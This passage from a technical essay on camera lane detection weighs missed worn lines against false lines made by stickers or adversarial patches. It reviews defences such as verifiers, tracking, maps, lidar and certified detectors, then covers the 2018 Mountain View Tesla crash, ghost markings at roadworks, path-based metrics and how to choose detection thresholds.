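The design gives some reason to expect a high loss. The verifier's input is a strip containing little besides the line and the asphalt next to it. If the detector has inferred a worn line from the curb or the other lines, the strip leaves out most of that evidence and shows bare road, which resembles the fakes in the verifier's training data.

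A fabricated marking poses the opposite problem, because a sticker along the reported line gives the verifier a straight, bright stripe much like a real line. The attacks in the table use image noise to produce a line along a path the attacker chose, so they don't show how the verifier would handle the Tesla stickers. Xu and colleagues suggest adding fakes tailored to expected attacks. If those included faint stripes, the verifier would have to distinguish them from worn paint, as a detector trained on hard negatives does.

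#### A stronger attack might do better

The straightening step blocks the gradient, so the adaptive attack works in two stages. It first changes the image until the detector outputs the intended line. It then changes the straightened strip until the verifier accepts it, and maps those changes back onto the image. The second stage can undo part of the first, and the attack doesn't optimize the two together.

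Repeating both stages of the attack up to four times made it weaker. The verifier then accepted only 4.4 percent of fakes, compared with 9.8 percent after a single pass, while it rejected about 4 percent of real lines in both cases. The drop suggests that the stages interfere with each other. An attack that optimised both goals at once might get more fakes through than the table shows, but the paper leaves this to future work.

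The figures for patches also need caution because the test differed noticeably from what would happen in a car. The patches affected only the area around them and couldn't create the whole line. To keep the attack stable, the researchers cut the strip along the line the attacker wanted instead of fitting it to what the detector reported.

The verifier takes only about three milliseconds per frame and reduced the system's speed from 29.8 to 27 frames per second. But even when it works, it may leave the car without any lines. The attack on every pixel removed all traces of the real ones, so rejecting the fake line replaces a false detection with a missed one. The rejection at least signals that something is wrong, but Xu and colleagues don't say what the car should do next.

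### Consistency over time

A check that depends on the same detector offers little protection. In the real-car test by Sato and colleagues, the lane departure warning did not go off because it used the lane detector that the attack had misled. The forward collision warning came on in five of the ten crashes, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

Earlier frames provide some further evidence. A Kalman filter predicts where each line should be in the next frame from its past position and the car's motion, then corrects the prediction with the new detection:

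$$\text{new estimate}=\text{prediction}+K\times(\text{detection}-\text{prediction})$$

The gain $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and is small when detections have been noisy. With $K=0.2$, the estimate moves 67 percent of the way to a shifted line in five frames and 89 percent in ten, or half a second at 20 frames per second. The filter therefore smooths out brief errors but gradually follows lasting ones. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, such tracking stopped roughly three in five false lines, but the researchers didn't measure its effect on real lines.

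A simpler rule accepts a line only if the detector has found it in enough recent frames. Suppose that the detector finds a worn line in 60 percent of frames, a flickering false line in 20 percent and a well-placed sticker in 90 percent, and that frames are independent:

| Rule | Worn line missed | Flickering false line accepted | Sticker accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the current frame | 40% | 20% | 90% |
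| Found in at least 3 of 5 frames | 32% | 6% | 99% |
| Found in at least 4 of 5 frames | 66% | 0.7% | 92% |

Requiring a line to be detected in three frames out of five reduces both missed lines and flickering false lines, because the extra frames add information. The stricter rule misses many worn lines. Neither rule helps against the sticker. The real gain would be smaller because neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector that misses a worn line once will probably miss it again.

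*AD² (2026)* proposes training a network to detect attacks by comparing overlapping views from three cameras at two successive moments. Noise injected into one camera's picture should make the views inconsistent. But a sticker or a stripe of sunlight is physically on the road, so it appears in the right place in every view and moves through the picture as paint would. The cameras' views would then be consistent with each other, which would support the false line.

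### Maps

A stored map of lane line positions can reduce both errors. The car can use it to fill in a line where the paint has gone and to flag a detected line that isn't on the map. Sato and colleagues propose this as a defence but expect false alarms, because the car may misjudge its position or heading and the detector makes ordinary mistakes. A heading error of one degree shifts a mapped line by 0.7 metres 40 metres ahead of the car. A check strict enough to catch a small sideways shift would often raise false alarms because of such errors.

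The map also has to be current. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving (2025)* explains that people must mark road geometry to the centimetre and validate the result, and that detecting every later change is still an open problem. Its example is a construction area on a campus, for which the researchers couldn't obtain a correct map. An outdated map can make the car reject newly painted lines and keep ones that a road crew has removed.

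*Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng et al., 2025) prepares its network for imperfect maps by training it in three conditions: with no stored information, with its own earlier predictions, and with both those predictions and a map. The network draws whole maps rather than verifying lanes, but the same method could teach a verifier to work when the map is missing. A verifier could also use paths that vehicles have driven. *D2HDMap* reports that these take less effort to create and update than a full map, and it adds larger position errors during training to make its network more tolerant of them.

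An attacker may also falsify the car's position on the map. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving (2023)* uses detected lane lines to catch this. The paper notes that lane detectors can be attacked too, so a disagreement between the lines and the map position shows that something is wrong but not which source to believe.

Maps that the car builds from its own cameras as it drives are less independent, because whatever misleads the lane detector may also cause errors in the map. Lou and colleagues showed that an attacker can also target such maps directly.

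### Lidar, road edges and other traffic

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving (2020)* explains that lidar also records the strength of the reflection at each point. Paint reflects laser light differently from asphalt, so a computer can find lane lines in these measurements. This could recover lines that the camera misses because of glare or darkness.

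Lidar should also expose false lines made of light, because a projected stripe or a gap in a shadow doesn't change how the road reflects the laser. A white sticker does change the reflection, and might look like paint to both the camera and the lidar. Lidar also can't find a line where the paint has completely gone. Attackers can use a laser to inject false lidar points, even very close to the car. Cost has been another obstacle. In 2020, Sato and colleagues put it at $4,000 or more per car and reported that driver-assistance systems on sale generally used neither lidar nor detailed maps.

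Other parts of the scene are visible to an ordinary camera:

- **Road edges:** A curb or barrier can reveal an outer lane boundary without paint and contradict a line that would lead off the road. It doesn't show how the road between the curbs is divided.
- **Other vehicles' paths:** Cars ahead show where a lane runs when its lines have worn away. If several drive straight across a reported line, it is probably false. This fails on an empty road, and it misleads when the cars are changing lanes or avoiding an obstacle.
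- **An opposing lane:** Oncoming traffic or the type of centre line can reveal that a planned path leads into the wrong lane. Tencent Keen Security Lab suggested this check after the Tesla test. It limits the harm from a false line without having to identify the line as false, but it can't recover a missed one. It would also give no warning of a false line that leads off the right side of the road, and might wrongly stop a car where roadworks send traffic onto the other side.

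### Guarantees against only one error

*DetectorGuard* runs an ordinary object detector alongside a second network that an attacker's patch can influence only to a limited extent. It raises an alarm if the second network finds something where the ordinary detector reports no object. For some objects, there is a mathematical proof that no single patch of a given size can hide the object without triggering the alarm.

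In the reverse case, where only the ordinary detector reports an object, the system accepts the report because the second network misses many real objects. An attacker can therefore pass the check by making the ordinary detector report an object that doesn't exist. The researchers propose another classifier to recheck each reported object, but they offer no proof for it.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) covers one part of the image after another and runs an ordinary detector on what remains. With 30 dividing lines in each direction, this gives 120 partly covered images, at least some of which hide an adversarial patch completely. The system keeps every object found in any of these images and removes duplicates. On a set of everyday photographs, it guaranteed detection of 58.9 percent of objects when the patch was far from the object and 18.0 percent when the patch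 lay on top of it.

This rule makes hiding an object harder, but an attacker can invent one by fooling the detector on a single picture. Even in tests without an attack, accepting less certain detections from the covered pictures increased the share of guaranteed objects but also added incorrect detections.

The same choice arises whenever a car combines several sources of evidence about a lane line. Suppose that each source misses 20 percent of real lines and reports 10 percent of false ones, and that their errors are independent. In the last two columns, an attacker fully controls one source:

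| Rule for accepting a line | Real lines missed | False lines accepted | Missed when the attacker hides a line from one source | Accepted when the attacker fakes a line in one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 20% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two sources | 4% | 19% | 20% | 100% |
| Both of two sources | 36% | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| At least two of three sources | 10% | 3% | 36% | 19% |

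With two sources, accepting a line that either one detects protects best against hidden markings but gives no protection against fake ones, and requiring both to agree does the opposite. A majority vote among three sources reduces both errors, even if no single source is more accurate than before. This assumes that the sources' errors are independent, but three networks that process images of the same sticker from the same camera could easily all be wrong together.

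### Driving without a list of lines

Some recent systems go straight from camera images to a path or a steering command. These *end-to-end* systems don't have to output lane lines before steering, so they lack the step at which a verifier like that of Xu and colleagues would act.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model (2025)* describes how to train such a steering network in a simulator built from recordings of human driving. One version of the simulator shifts recorded images to show the road from a new position, and another uses a neural network to generate the images. The steering networks learned basic driving without hand-written rules for particular manoeuvres, and the developers report that these networks can assist drivers in real cars.

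In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted OpenPilot's production network and came third in an international competition for end-to-end driving. They used a map during training to teach the network to correct its sideways position. This differs from checking detected lines against a map while driving, which could reveal that a sticker is not a real lane marking. They left the image-processing part of the network unchanged, so any tendency it had to mistake stickers for paint presumably remains. To control speed, they kept a layer of explicit rules that uses the estimated position of the vehicle ahead.

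*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0 (2026)* trains a driving network in generated scenes by rewarding good outcomes. The trained network had fewer collisions, completed more scenarios and stayed within the permitted driving area more often than an earlier end-to-end network. Such training could in principle teach a network how much each kind of line error matters if the scenes include worn and fabricated markings, but these measures don't distinguish the effects of worn markings from those of fabricated ones.

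Research on maps that cars draw as they drive has moved towards combining more sources. *Driver2Map (2026)* adds a simple road map and satellite images to the car's cameras. When it fails, it still gets the general layout of the road mostly right, but thin lane dividers and short lane segments are incomplete or misplaced. A lane check would need those details. Its developers describe existing methods, including their own, as laboratory prototypes.

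An end-to-end system still needs a check, even though it has no list of detected lines. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System (2025)* reports accidents in all its simulated attacks on OpenPilot and calls for additional safety mechanisms. A simple alarm for driving too close to a line would give false alarms, since OpenPilot came within seven centimetres of a lane line in one of the tests even without an attack. To check an end-to-end system for both errors, testers would have to erase or add a marking in an otherwise identical scene and compare the car's paths.

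## What a missed line and a false line cost on the road

The harm from a detection error depends on how the car responds and whether the driver steps in. In principle, a missed line is the safer error, because software that finds no lane can warn the driver and hand over control, while software that finds a false line keeps driving as normal. But in a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, a Tesla apparently lost track of a worn line, used another real line in its place, and gave no warning.

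### What the car does after each error

*Effectiveness of Contrast Markings on Roadways and Orange Markings in Work Zones* (Williamson and Lin, 2023) describes two simpler alternatives to lane centering. Lane-departure warning only alerts the driver, while lane-keeping assistance also corrects the car's position if the driver doesn't respond. With a warning system, a missed line means the driver gets no alert when the car drifts, and a false line causes a needless alert, but the driver is steering in both cases. With lane centering, the same errors can change the car's path.

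A lane-centering system that misses one line can still estimate the middle of the lane from the other line and the usual lane width. Tesla's Autosteer also steered by the vehicle directly ahead, and some other cars use radar to do the same when the lines aren't visible. If Autosteer's cameras and sensors provided too little information, the display showed a message that Autosteer was temporarily unavailable. If the driver ignored the alerts, the car slowed down in its lane with its hazard lights on.

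Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, point out that a detector may miss the left line of the car's own lane but find the left line of the next lane over, and that the steering software may then confuse the two. If both lanes are 3.6 metres wide, the midpoint between the reported lines moves 1.8 metres to the left, onto the line that the detector missed. A false line one metre inside the lane would move the midpoint by half a metre. A missed line can therefore take a car further off course than a false one, and the error is just as hard to detect because the software still has a line on each side.

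### The crash at Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was driving south on US Highway 101 with Autopilot on. The lane to its left was an exit lane, and the two lanes split around a *gore*, a paved wedge that isn't meant for traffic. The wedge was 192 metres long and 5.3 metres wide at the far end, where a crash cushion stood in front of a concrete barrier. The car steered into the wedge and hit the cushion, and the driver died.

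The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's path from its stored data. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gives this sequence:

| Time before impact | Distance to the cushion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 seconds | 171 metres | Autosteer turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left while the car follows another vehicle |
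| 3.9 seconds | 114 metres | The car is inside the wedge, no longer detects a vehicle ahead and accelerates from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | The car hits the cushion at 71 mph, without any braking or steering by the driver |

A white line ran along each side of the wedge. The right line, which was also the left line of the car's lane, was worn and faded along the first half of the wedge. The left line, next to the exit lane, was easier to see. Tesla's engineers thought that Autosteer had probably lost its lane line briefly, picked up the stronger left line, or both. The NTSB couldn't establish the exact reason. Bright sun was shining towards the camera, but the investigators judged that a person could readily see the lines.

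The car's position suggests that the software made another mistake besides replacing one line. If the wedge widened evenly, it was about 2.1 metres wide where the car was 3.9 seconds from impact. Using the wedge's far line instead of the worn one would have moved the middle of the lane by half that width, about 1.1 metres. But the NTSB puts the car near the centre of the wedge at that moment, almost 3 metres from the middle of its old lane. The software may by then have taken the wedge for the lane and the worn line for the lane's right-hand edge, which would explain the car's position. In Jing and colleagues' test, stickers pulled the Tesla off course, and it then similarly mistook the road's centre line for the right-hand edge of its lane. Both lines at Mountain View marked real lane boundaries, so there may have been no false line there.

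Autosteer gave no alert as it steered into the wedge. Its only regular check on the driver was a timer that ran while the driver's hands were off the wheel, and in these conditions the first visual warning came after three minutes. A game was running on the driver's phone, and the NTSB blames both the limits of Autopilot and the driver's distraction. If an alert had come when the car began to steer left, a driver with the average reaction time of 2.5 seconds would have had 3.4 seconds left to brake or steer.

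In June 2018, Tesla added a feature that immediately alerts drivers whose hands are off the wheel if the software detects unusual lane lines, or if it finds no valid lane and no vehicle ahead. The NTSB doesn't know whether this would have prevented the Mountain View crash. The car was still following another vehicle when it turned left, so an alert for having no valid lane could have come no earlier than 3.9 seconds before impact. After an average reaction time, the driver would have had 1.4 seconds left to act. If the software had identified the wedge as a normal lane, that alert wouldn't have come at all.

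GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that another update, version 2018.10.4, was meant to help Autopilot recognise poor and faded markings. Tesla tried 13 times to send it to this car before the crash, but every attempt failed because of a poor connection. The update might have helped the car keep tracking the worn line, but neither source gives its effect on false lines.

The same error can have very different consequences. On at least two earlier mornings, the car had steered left in what appears to be the same area, and the driver had steered it back within two seconds. The NTSB also concluded that he would most likely have survived the crash if the cushion had been repaired after a Toyota Prius hit it 11 days earlier. *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, from IIHS, a road-safety research institute funded by American insurers, describes a similar crash in Hayward, California,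 in 2017, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a divider between lanes and the driver was unhurt. The institute adds that its test drives suggest lane markings and seams in the road may confuse Autopilot.

### Old lines that still show at roadworks

When road crews move a lane, they remove its old lines but often leave visible traces, called *ghost markings*. DeDene and Dupont, in *Orange Work Zone Pavement Markings*, describe them as a persistent problem during the rebuilding of Wisconsin's busiest freeway interchange, near Milwaukee, where snow and salt also hid the current lines in the winter of 2013–14. In such conditions, a detector may have to find a faint real line and ignore a faint false one in the same image. The weather can change which is easier to see. Traffic Technology Today's *Highways England aiming to solve the problem of ghost road markings* notes that bright sunshine or rain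 often makes ghost markings more troublesome for human drivers.

Brightness alone can't distinguish a worn line from a ghost marking. Williamson and Lin cite earlier research which found that a camera system needs a marking to be at least 5 millicandelas per square metre per lux brighter than the road surface. A worn line and a ghost marking of equal brightness would either both meet this threshold or both miss it.

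However, not every ghost marking misleads a car. Williamson and Lin also tested a sample of cars with driver assistance and found that they didn't detect ghost markings in the middle of a lane or ones that crossed the lane lines at an angle. But these positions fit a normal lane least well. A harder test would be a ghost marking that runs parallel to the new line, half a metre to one side, or one that continues a real line across a gap, as the Tesla stickers did. The result also concerns only false lines, so it doesn't show how well the same cars detected worn lines.

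The study focused on orange paint, which some American states have tried for temporary lines. The test cars detected all the orange lines. At the two sites examined, lane-departure crashes were 74 percent lower on average, although this figure mostly reflects how people drive. Colour can give a camera a second cue for telling a new line from an old white or yellow one, so it could reduce both missed and false lines. This only works if the detector uses colour, but Williamson and Lin mention that greyscale processing can make a detection system cheaper.

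### What F1 leaves out

If the harm from an error depends on where the car goes, the number of correctly detected lines may be a poor measure of safety. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier study by Sato and Chen, tested this with four detectors from different families. In one attack, a program drew a line on the road in the camera image and searched by trial and error for the start, end and width that shifted the detected lines most.

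The researchers measured F1 on 30 clips from TuSimple, attacking each clip once to the left and once to the right. They then simulated 40 attacks on recorded highway drives, with OpenPilot's software steering. An attack succeeded if it moved the car more than 0.735 metres in the intended direction within the usual 2.5 seconds. For drives without an attack, the table gives the share in which the car strayed that far from the human driver's path.

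| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, drawn line | Car strays, no attack | Drawn line succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT (anchor) | 88% | 63% | 20% | 90% |
| SCNN (segmentation) | 75% | 37% | 30% | 58% |
| Qin and colleagues' detector (row-wise) | 77% | 35% | 25% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet (parametric) | 50% | 43% | 5% | 30% |

LaneATT had the best F1 with and without the drawn line, but the drawn line diverted its car most often. PolyLaneNet had the worst F1 on ordinary pictures and was the hardest to divert. The other three detectors besides LaneATT rank in the same order by F1 under the drawn line as in the driving test, so the paper overstates the difference when it calls the two sets of results completely opposite.

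Some of the difference may also come from the tests. The F1 scores and the drives used different datasets, and LaneATT may have adapted too closely to TuSimple's brighter pictures. PolyLaneNet tends to predict straight lines, which helps on mostly straight highways. The search also seems to have been bad at attacking PolyLaneNet. When either direction counted as a success, lines designed against PolyLaneNet diverted its car in 48 percent of scenarios, while lines designed against LaneATT diverted the same car in 90 percent. PolyLaneNet was therefore much easier to mislead than its own row in the table suggests.

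#### Measuring the car's path

In their 2022 paper, Sato and Chen removed the mismatch between datasets by measuring F1 and driving on the same 100 one-second clips. They also proposed a score for the driving itself, called end-to-end lateral deviation:

$$\text{E2E-LD}=\max_{t\le T_E}\,|L_t-C_t|$$

Here $L_t$ is the car's sideways position at time $t$, $C_t$ is the centre of the lane, and $T_E$ is the length of the test, in this case one second. The score is the furthest the car gets from the centre of its lane, so lower is better. The attack in this test was the dirty-road patch.

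| Detector | F1, no attack | Deviation, no attack | F1, patch | Deviation, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 0.75 | 0.21 m | 0.14 | 0.72 m |
| SCNN | 0.84 | 0.21 m | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| Qin and colleagues' detector | 0.81 | 0.18 m | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.50 | 0.20 m | 0.13 | 0.38 m |

Without an attack, cars using the four detectors drove almost equally well despite large differences in F1. With the patch, PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 but the smallest deviation. Its lines tended to stay parallel to the real ones even where they were too far away to count as correct, and a car following such lines settles slightly off centre. The patch bent SCNN's lines sharply, and following bent lines takes a car out of the lane.

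Sato and Chen also checked, for each detector, whether clips with a higher F1 had a smaller deviation. Without an attack, the correlation was between −0.55 and −0.60. They count this against F1, but a useful measure should correlate negatively with deviation, because a smaller deviation is better. The attacked clips provide stronger evidence against F1. In those clips, the correlation was between −0.06 and −0.28, so F1 accounted for at most 8 percent of the variation in how far the car strayed.

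Simulating the whole drive takes too much computation to use during training, so the paper also proposes a shortcut. It simulates the effect of one frame's detected lines, assumes perfect detection for the next few frames, and records how far the car strays. Under attack, this distance correlated with the full simulation's result at 0.93 or more. Part of that agreement probably arises because the shortcut starts from wherever earlier errors have already taken the car.

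*EPSM* (2025) scores lane detection by danger as well as distance. It compares the average gap between the detected and true lane with a limit based on the widths of the lane and the car. If the gap reaches 80 percent of that limit, the score also considers whether the detected lane runs into oncoming traffic and how fast a collision would be. This would penalise the Tesla junction error heavily. As described, though, the extra penalty applies only to oncoming lanes, so it presumably would not apply to a detected lane that runs into a barrier, as at Mountain View.

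Path measures show the harm but not whether a missed line or a false line caused it, so a designer still needs separate counts of each. Both of Sato and Chen's studies left the real markings in place, so the results apply to fabricated lines and patches, not to worn paint.

### Errors that the rest of the system absorbs

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites misdetection results showing that, in a complete system with tracking, planning and control, a detector can also fail often without much effect on the car. Tracking may be one reason. At 20 frames per second, a tracker that needs one detection every half second has ten frames in which to get it. If the detector misses the line in 70 percent of frames and the misses are independent, it misses all ten only 2.8 percent of the time, so the tracker would nearly always keep the line. But worn paint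 and stickers usually affect many frames in a row.

The platform study's own tests used two small cars without such later stages. A network picked a point for the car to aim at, and a simple controller steered towards it. When a projector put false lane lines on the floor, the cars steered far off their normal course, but the computer's workload hardly changed. An attack that recalculated noise for each camera frame slowed processing noticeably, so a monitor that watches for delays could catch it but not the projected lines. This supports the view that a false line is hard to detect without examining the lines themselves.

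When a driver-assistance system misses a line and hands control back, the handover helps only if the driver can see where the lane runs. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, published a survey of 1,693 drivers in January 2026. According to The Independent's *The road issue causing ‘frightening’ number of drivers to be involved*, 63 percent said faded markings had forced them to guess their lane position, 38 percent had ended up in the wrong lane, and 16 percent reported a near miss.

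These figures are self-reported and count drivers rather than errors per mile, so they don't show whether people are better than a detector at finding worn lines. The published figures also cover only faded markings, not misleading ones. Still, they suggest that a car that hands over control on a worn road will often hand it to a driver who also has to guess where the lane is, although a driver who knows the lane is unclear can at least slow down.

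### Setting the threshold

A designer who chooses a threshold by cost needs to know how much worse a false line is than a missed one. Suppose that drivers fail to correct the car 1 percent of the time after a warning and 10 percent of the time without one, and that the resulting harm is the same. Suppose also that false lines never cause a warning. The answer then depends on how many missed lines go unnoticed because another line takes their place, as seems to have happened at Mountain View:

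| Missed lines that cause no warning | Cost of a false line relative to a missed one | Probability needed to report a line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 91% |
| One in five | 3.6 | 78% |
| Half | 1.8 | 65% |

The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much the case for a cautious detector depends on reliable warnings. All three probabilities are well above the roughly 40 percent that gives the best F1 on CULane, so under these assumptions a detector tuned for that benchmark would accept too many false lines.

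Deliberate attacks matter less in choosing the threshold than their success rates suggest, because the attacks described in earlier sections were all researchers' tests, whereas worn paint is common. In the earlier model with two bell curves, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 1.95 cut the success rate of an attacker's best stripe out of ten by about 70 percentage points, but it also raised the share of worn lines missed by about 45 points.

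If a car met one such attack for every million worn lines, the higher threshold would add about 448,000 missed lines and prevent 0.7 false ones. As a defence against attackers alone, it would be worthwhile only if a false line were at least about 640,000 times as harmful as a missed one. But the higher threshold also rejects tar seams and ghost markings. If these are as common as worn lines, raising the threshold is worthwhile once a false line is more than 2.2 times as harmful as a missed one. Designers should therefore set the threshold mainly for the tar seams and ghost markings that cars meet every day.

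These averages understate the danger at a location an attacker chooses. One set of stickers can affect every passing car of the same model, and the attacker can place it where a wrong turn leads into oncoming traffic. Moving the threshold to prevent this would also reject more worn lines everywhere else. Lane verification, or a check for an opposing lane, could target the dangerous cases while rejecting fewer worn lines.

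The software could also use two thresholds, steering by candidates that score above the higher one, ignoring those below the lower one and alerting the driver to the rest. In the same model, with thresholds of 0.25 and 1.25, it ignores 10.6 percent of worn lines and steers by 10.6 percent of other stripes, compared with 22.7 percent each for a single threshold of 0.75. But about 30 percent of candidates cause an alert, far too many for a driver to take seriously. With the better detector, whose average scores lie 3 apart, thresholds of 1 and 2 reduce both errors from 6.7 to 2.3 percent, and about 14 percent of candidates cause an alert.
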